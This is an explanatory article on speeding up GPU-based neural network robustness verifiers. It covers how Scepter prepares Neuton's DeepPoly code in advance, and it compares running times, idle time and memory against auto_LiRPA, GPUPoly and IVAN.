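In a GPU verifier, the GPU does the arithmetic, while the CPU determines which blocks of coefficients to multiply, how to store the result and which operation to start next. The GPU sits idle until the CPU has made these decisions. Scepter, which Singh and colleagues presented in November 2026, makes most of them once for each network architecture, before any analysis starts.

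### Choices that don't depend on the numbers

The small convolutional network from the Scepter paper has seven inputs x0 to x6, a convolution that produces h0 to h4, a ReLU layer, and a second convolution that produces the outputs y0 to y2. Back-substituting the outputs takes two products, each with some bookkeeping and some arithmetic.

| Step | Bookkeeping | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Through the ReLU layer | Find the block of ReLU slopes; reserve 3 coefficients per output | Multiply 9 coefficients by slopes |
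| Through the first convolution | Find the block of filter weights; reserve 5 coefficients per output | Compute 15 coefficients |

The bookkeeping follows from the layer sizes, filter widths and strides. With the filters used earlier, (2, 1, −1) and (1, 2, 1), and an input region on which h1 is unstable with an upper slope of 0.5, the bound on y0 has the coefficients (2, 3, 2, 0, −1). On a region where h1 is always positive, its slope is 1 and the coefficients become (2, 5, 3, −1, −1). The middle three coefficients have changed, but all five still belong to x0 to x4. New weights would also change the coefficients but not their positions.

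A general program still works out the positions again in every run. This matters little when the arithmetic is slow, but on a GPU the arithmetic can finish before the CPU has prepared the next operation, leaving the GPU idle.

Some choices also depend on the values of the coefficients. Neuton, the system on which Scepter builds, keeps substituting until no nonzero coefficient still needs replacing. To check this, the CPU has to wait for the GPU's latest result, and the GPU then has to wait while the CPU decides whether to continue. Even when very little data is copied, the two processors take turns instead of working at the same time.

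### How Neuton turns a rule for one neuron into tensor code

Researchers usually define an analysis by what happens to a single neuron, but fast code has to process whole layers as tensors (arrays of numbers with any number of dimensions). Singh and colleagues built Neuton to translate single-neuron definitions into tensor code. Its input is a specification in ConstraintFlow, a small language for describing verifiers, and the specification for DeepPoly is 27 lines long.

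The specification leaves out the tensor operations, so Neuton has to infer them. For example, the upper bound on x8 in the toy network at one point has the coefficients (0.5, −1) for x3 and x4, whose definitions have the coefficient rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The correct step multiplies the first row by 0.5 and the second by −1, then adds the rows, which gives (−0.5, 1.5). Multiplying the columns by 0.5 and −1 before adding the rows gives (1, 0) instead. Both versions run without an error, and PyTorch's default rule for combining a vector with a matrix would produce the wrong one.

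Neuton avoids such mistakes by recording what each dimension stands for, such as the neurons under analysis or the neurons in their bounds. It also records which values repeat along a dimension, and copies them only when an operation needs it. For a whole layer, the literal translation repeats both matrices to form a three-dimensional array, multiplies entry by entry and sums along one dimension. With 1,000 neurons in each dimension, that array has a billion entries. Neuton detects this pattern and replaces it with an ordinary matrix product, which never stores the array.

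A second rewriting rule deals with the choice between a neuron's lower and upper line. Neuton turns the "if positive, otherwise" into a sum of two products, one for each sign, so that matrix products can handle this step too. Without the rewriting rules, DeepPoly and three related analyses took 32 times as long on average. Peak memory for the analyses that use back-substitution rose by a factor of 31 to 130, and some runs ran out of memory.

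Much of the bookkeeping remains because Neuton generates code that works for any network. The layer sizes are not known until the code runs, so it has to choose storage formats and test its stopping conditions during the analysis. This generality slows the analysis only a little on four CPU cores, where Neuton reached 0.73 times the speed of auto_LiRPA on DeepPoly. The gap is much wider on a GPU, where Scepter's measurements on the 28 smallest networks imply that Neuton took almost four times as long as auto_LiRPA.

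### Running the program once without numbers

Scepter prepares the analysis by running Neuton's code on tensors that have a shape but contain no numbers. This trial run is enough to determine where every result will go and how often each loop will repeat. Scepter then writes a new program that contains only tensor operations, with the loops written out as a list of steps and the layer sizes as constants.

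The weights, the input region and ε are inputs to the new program, so a developer who retrains a network without changing its layers can keep using the same program. Changing the architecture, analysis, input shape or batch size requires another program.

The trial run can't test whether a coefficient is zero, so Scepter keeps track of the neurons that could appear in a bound and substitutes for all of them. Some of their coefficients will be zero, but substituting for a neuron with a zero coefficient adds nothing, so the bounds stay the same in exact arithmetic. Scepter does, however, perform some multiplications by zero that a general program might have skipped.

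Other choices depend on values computed during the analysis. BoxPoly, for instance, must identify the unstable neurons before it can refine them. Scepter leaves such choices to the CPU and prepares the calculations between them in advance.

A plain list of tensor operations also suits torch.compile, PyTorch's compiler, which can merge successive operations and avoid storing intermediate results. In a test on ten networks, preparation alone made Neuton's DeepPoly 10.6 times faster, and compiling the prepared program made it another 1.8 times faster. Compiling Neuton's general code without preparing it first made it at least 2.2 times slower, because choices made on the CPU broke up the compilation hundreds of times per network and left no stretch of arithmetic long enough to improve.

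If preparation did not change the arithmetic, the factor of 10.6 means the GPU had been busy for less than a tenth of Neuton's running time.

### Idle time and memory

Singh and colleagues tested Scepter on 44 networks, using an Nvidia A100 with 80 GB of memory and a limit of 1,000 seconds per run. The table shows the factor by which Scepter improved on each competitor when running DeepPoly. The factors are geometric means, which suit ratios because a doubling and a halving cancel out. IVAN is a verifier designed to check updated versions of a network.

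| Compared with | Running time | GPU idle time | Copying time | Peak memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuton | 30.7 | 128 | 2.34 | 3.14 |
| auto_LiRPA | 5.69 | 14.2 | 11.3 | 1.40 |
| GPUPoly | 6.57 | 3.52 | 2.69 | No comparison |
| IVAN | 22.3 | 2.74 | 2.83 | 11.2 |

Scepter reduced GPU idle time by a factor of 128 compared with Neuton, but copying time by a factor of only 2.34. Reduced copying therefore explains little of the improvement. With Neuton, the GPU had mostly been waiting for decisions computed on the CPU. In a typical batch, Neuton copied data from the GPU back to the CPU 127 times, while Scepter never did.

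In the comparison with GPUPoly, however, total time fell by more than idle time, so most of the gain must come from the periods when the GPU was working. Two features of GPUPoly probably contribute. It protects its bounds against rounding errors, which more than doubles the arithmetic, while Scepter has no such protection. It also analyzes one image at a time, which may leave much of a large GPU unused even during a calculation. Singh and colleagues left GPUPoly out of the memory comparison because it analyzes images singly, while the other tools hold a whole batch in memory.

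On CPUs, Scepter ran DeepPoly 5.58 times as fast as Neuton. The repeated bookkeeping still takes time there, but it doesn't leave a GPU idle.

### What the averages conceal

Of the 44 networks, 28 have fewer than 10,000 neurons, so the averages mostly reflect these smaller networks. The next table gives the DeepPoly speedups by network size, with the number of networks both tools completed in brackets.

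| Neurons | Over GPUPoly | Over auto_LiRPA | Over Neuton |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10,000 | 6.02 (28) | 8.48 (28) | 32.0 (28) |
| 10,000 to 100,000 | 6.61 (6) | 2.87 (7) | 25.8 (7) |
| 100,000 to 1 million | 9.32 (7) | 1.95 (6) | 30.7 (3) |

Scepter's advantage over auto_LiRPA shrinks to less than a factor of two on the large networks. On the PGD-trained ResNet18, Scepter took 8.4 seconds per image, auto_LiRPA 14.7 and GPUPoly 99. A smaller advantage is expected if Scepter saves time mainly by reducing idle time, because larger layers keep the GPU busy for longer between choices.

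Preparation also takes time, which these figures cannot include. Scepter analyzed a batch of 100 images on the smallest network in about 3 milliseconds, while Neuton's general code, which Scepter has to run through at least once beforehand, took 184 milliseconds. If preparing a program took a minute, Scepter would make up for it after about 300 images on a residual network with 55,000 neurons, where it saves 0.2 seconds per image compared with auto_LiRPA. On the smallest network, this would take almost 200,000 images. The largest speedups are therefore useful only when a verifier runs the same analysis a very large number of times.

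### Finishing the analysis is not the same as proving robustness

Scepter completed DeepPoly on ResNet50, with 2.94 million neurons, and on VGG-16, with 13.6 million. The largest network that any other DeepPoly implementation completed was ResNet34, with 968,000 neurons.

| Network | Images | ε | Scepter's DeepPoly | Scepter's CROWN-IBP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet50 | CIFAR-10 | 0.00004 | 190 s | 0.16 s |
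| VGG-16 | ImageNet | 0.000075 | 909 s | 2.4 s |

If pixel values run from 0 to 1, these radii are only about a hundredth and a fiftieth of one intensity step. For their PGD-trained CIFAR-10 networks, Müller and colleagues used a radius 50 times as large as the one for ResNet50.

A larger ε should hardly affect the running time, because the prepared program performs the same operations whatever the radius. But it would loosen the bounds, and a run counts as complete once it has computed bounds, even if they are too loose to prove anything. The running times therefore show that full back-substitution is feasible at this scale, but they don't show that it can prove robustness at a useful radius. At such small radii, CROWN-IBP might also prove much of what DeepPoly can, in less than a hundredth of the time. We would need to count the proofs from both methods to know whether DeepPoly's extra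 minutes are worthwhile.

α-β-CROWN completed neither network. Besides running out of memory on ResNet50, it ran out of time on VGG-16. Other settings might have let it finish, but even a leading verifier can't simply take on networks of this size.

### Thousands of small analyses

Complete verifiers calculate bounds repeatedly because branch and bound needs new bounds for both cases whenever it splits an unstable ReLU. Early complete verifiers solved a linear program for each case, usually one at a time on a CPU.

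In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) replaced most of these linear programs with CROWN bounds, which a GPU can compute for hundreds of cases at once. They compared their verifier with BaBSR, which uses linear programs but the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split. They tested both on three CIFAR-10 networks, called Base, Wide and Deep, with a limit of an hour per property. Each cell gives the figure for BaBSR first. The last column is the mean time divided by the mean number of cases.

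| Properties | Mean time | Mean number of cases | Timed out | Time per case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base, easy | 523 s / 12 s | 585 / 2,589 | 0% / 0% | 893 ms / 4.6 ms |
| Base, medium | 1,335 s / 42 s | 1,471 / 9,233 | 0% / 0% | 908 ms / 4.6 ms |
| Base, hard | 2,875 s / 634 s | 1,843 / 96,755 | 35% / 13% | 1,560 ms / 6.6 ms |
| Wide | 3,326 s / 375 s | 455 / 53,481 | 50% / 9% | 7,309 ms / 7.0 ms |
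| Deep | 2,855 s / 82 s | 365 / 1,439 | 54% / 2% | 7,822 ms / 57 ms |

On the easy properties, the GPU version examined more than four times as many cases but spent about 1/195 as much time on each, so it finished 44 times faster. A looser bound that is quick to compute can take less time overall than a tighter one that takes a second, even if it needs more splitting.

CROWN bounds can be tighter than those from a linear program, which takes the concrete bounds of the hidden neurons as given. Xu and colleagues adjust the slopes of the lower ReLU lines by gradient descent, which also tightens the hidden neurons' bounds and so improves the lines. In one of their examples, the resulting bounds were tighter than those from the linear program built with the original hidden bounds.

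Back-substitution does miss one thing that a linear program would notice. Consider a network with a single input x in [−1, 1] and the output

ReLU(x) − 3·ReLU(x − 0.5) + 1.1

The output is never below 0.6, and with well-chosen slopes a verifier could prove that it is positive without splitting any ReLUs. But suppose it splits both. One of the four resulting cases has x negative and x − 0.5 positive. The output formula for this case is 2.6 − 3x, which gives a lower bound of −0.4 at the largest input, x = 1. This bound is too low to prove that the output is positive, and no ReLU is left to split. No input belongs to this case, because x can't be below 0 and above 0.5 at once, but CROWN doesn't detect this because it fixes the two ReLUs without enforcing the corresponding conditions on x.

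Xu and colleagues prove that branch and bound with CROWN alone is incomplete for this reason. When splitting stops making progress, their verifier falls back on linear programs, which detect and discard impossible cases. In the experiments, it did so once 12,000 cases were unresolved. The GPU still does most of the computation.

### Splitting the input region

A verifier can also cut up the input region instead of the ReLUs. In the toy network, DeepPoly bounds x7 by 3 and therefore can't prove that x7 stays below 2.5. Cutting the range of x1 into three parts is enough:

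| Range of x1 | Upper line for x5 | Upper bound on x7 | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 0] | (x3 + 2)/3 | (2·x1 + 4)/3 | 1.33 |
| [0, 0.5] | 0.6·(x3 + 1) | 1.2·x1 + 1.2 | 1.8 |
| [0.5, 1] | 0.8·(x3 + 0.5) | 1.6·x1 + 0.8 | 2.4 |

The smaller ranges bring the upper lines closer to the ReLUs. All three analyses perform the same steps with different numbers, so a prepared program can run them all. However, the number of parts can grow exponentially with the number of inputs, so this approach is better suited to controllers with a few sensor readings than to images.

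Singh and colleagues tested Scepter on 80 stability properties of a neural network that controls a quadrotor drone. They ran the same splitting procedure once with Scepter computing the DeepPoly bounds and once with auto_LiRPA, allowing 25 seconds per property. The Scepter version solved each property within 19 seconds. The auto_LiRPA version solved 12 and timed out on the other 68, all of which the Scepter version proved.

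Scepter processed a median of 6.27 million subregions per second, about 5.4 times as many as auto_LiRPA. Much of the jump from 12 to 80 solved properties is therefore due to the time limit. At that ratio, a property that takes Scepter 19 seconds would take auto_LiRPA about 103 seconds, so a two-minute limit might have let both versions solve nearly all the properties.

The results of a second test, on safety certificates for nine control systems, are consistent with this interpretation. With a limit of 100 seconds per problem, Scepter solved 33 of 36 problems and auto_LiRPA solved 32, although Scepter was 3.37 times faster on the problems both solved.
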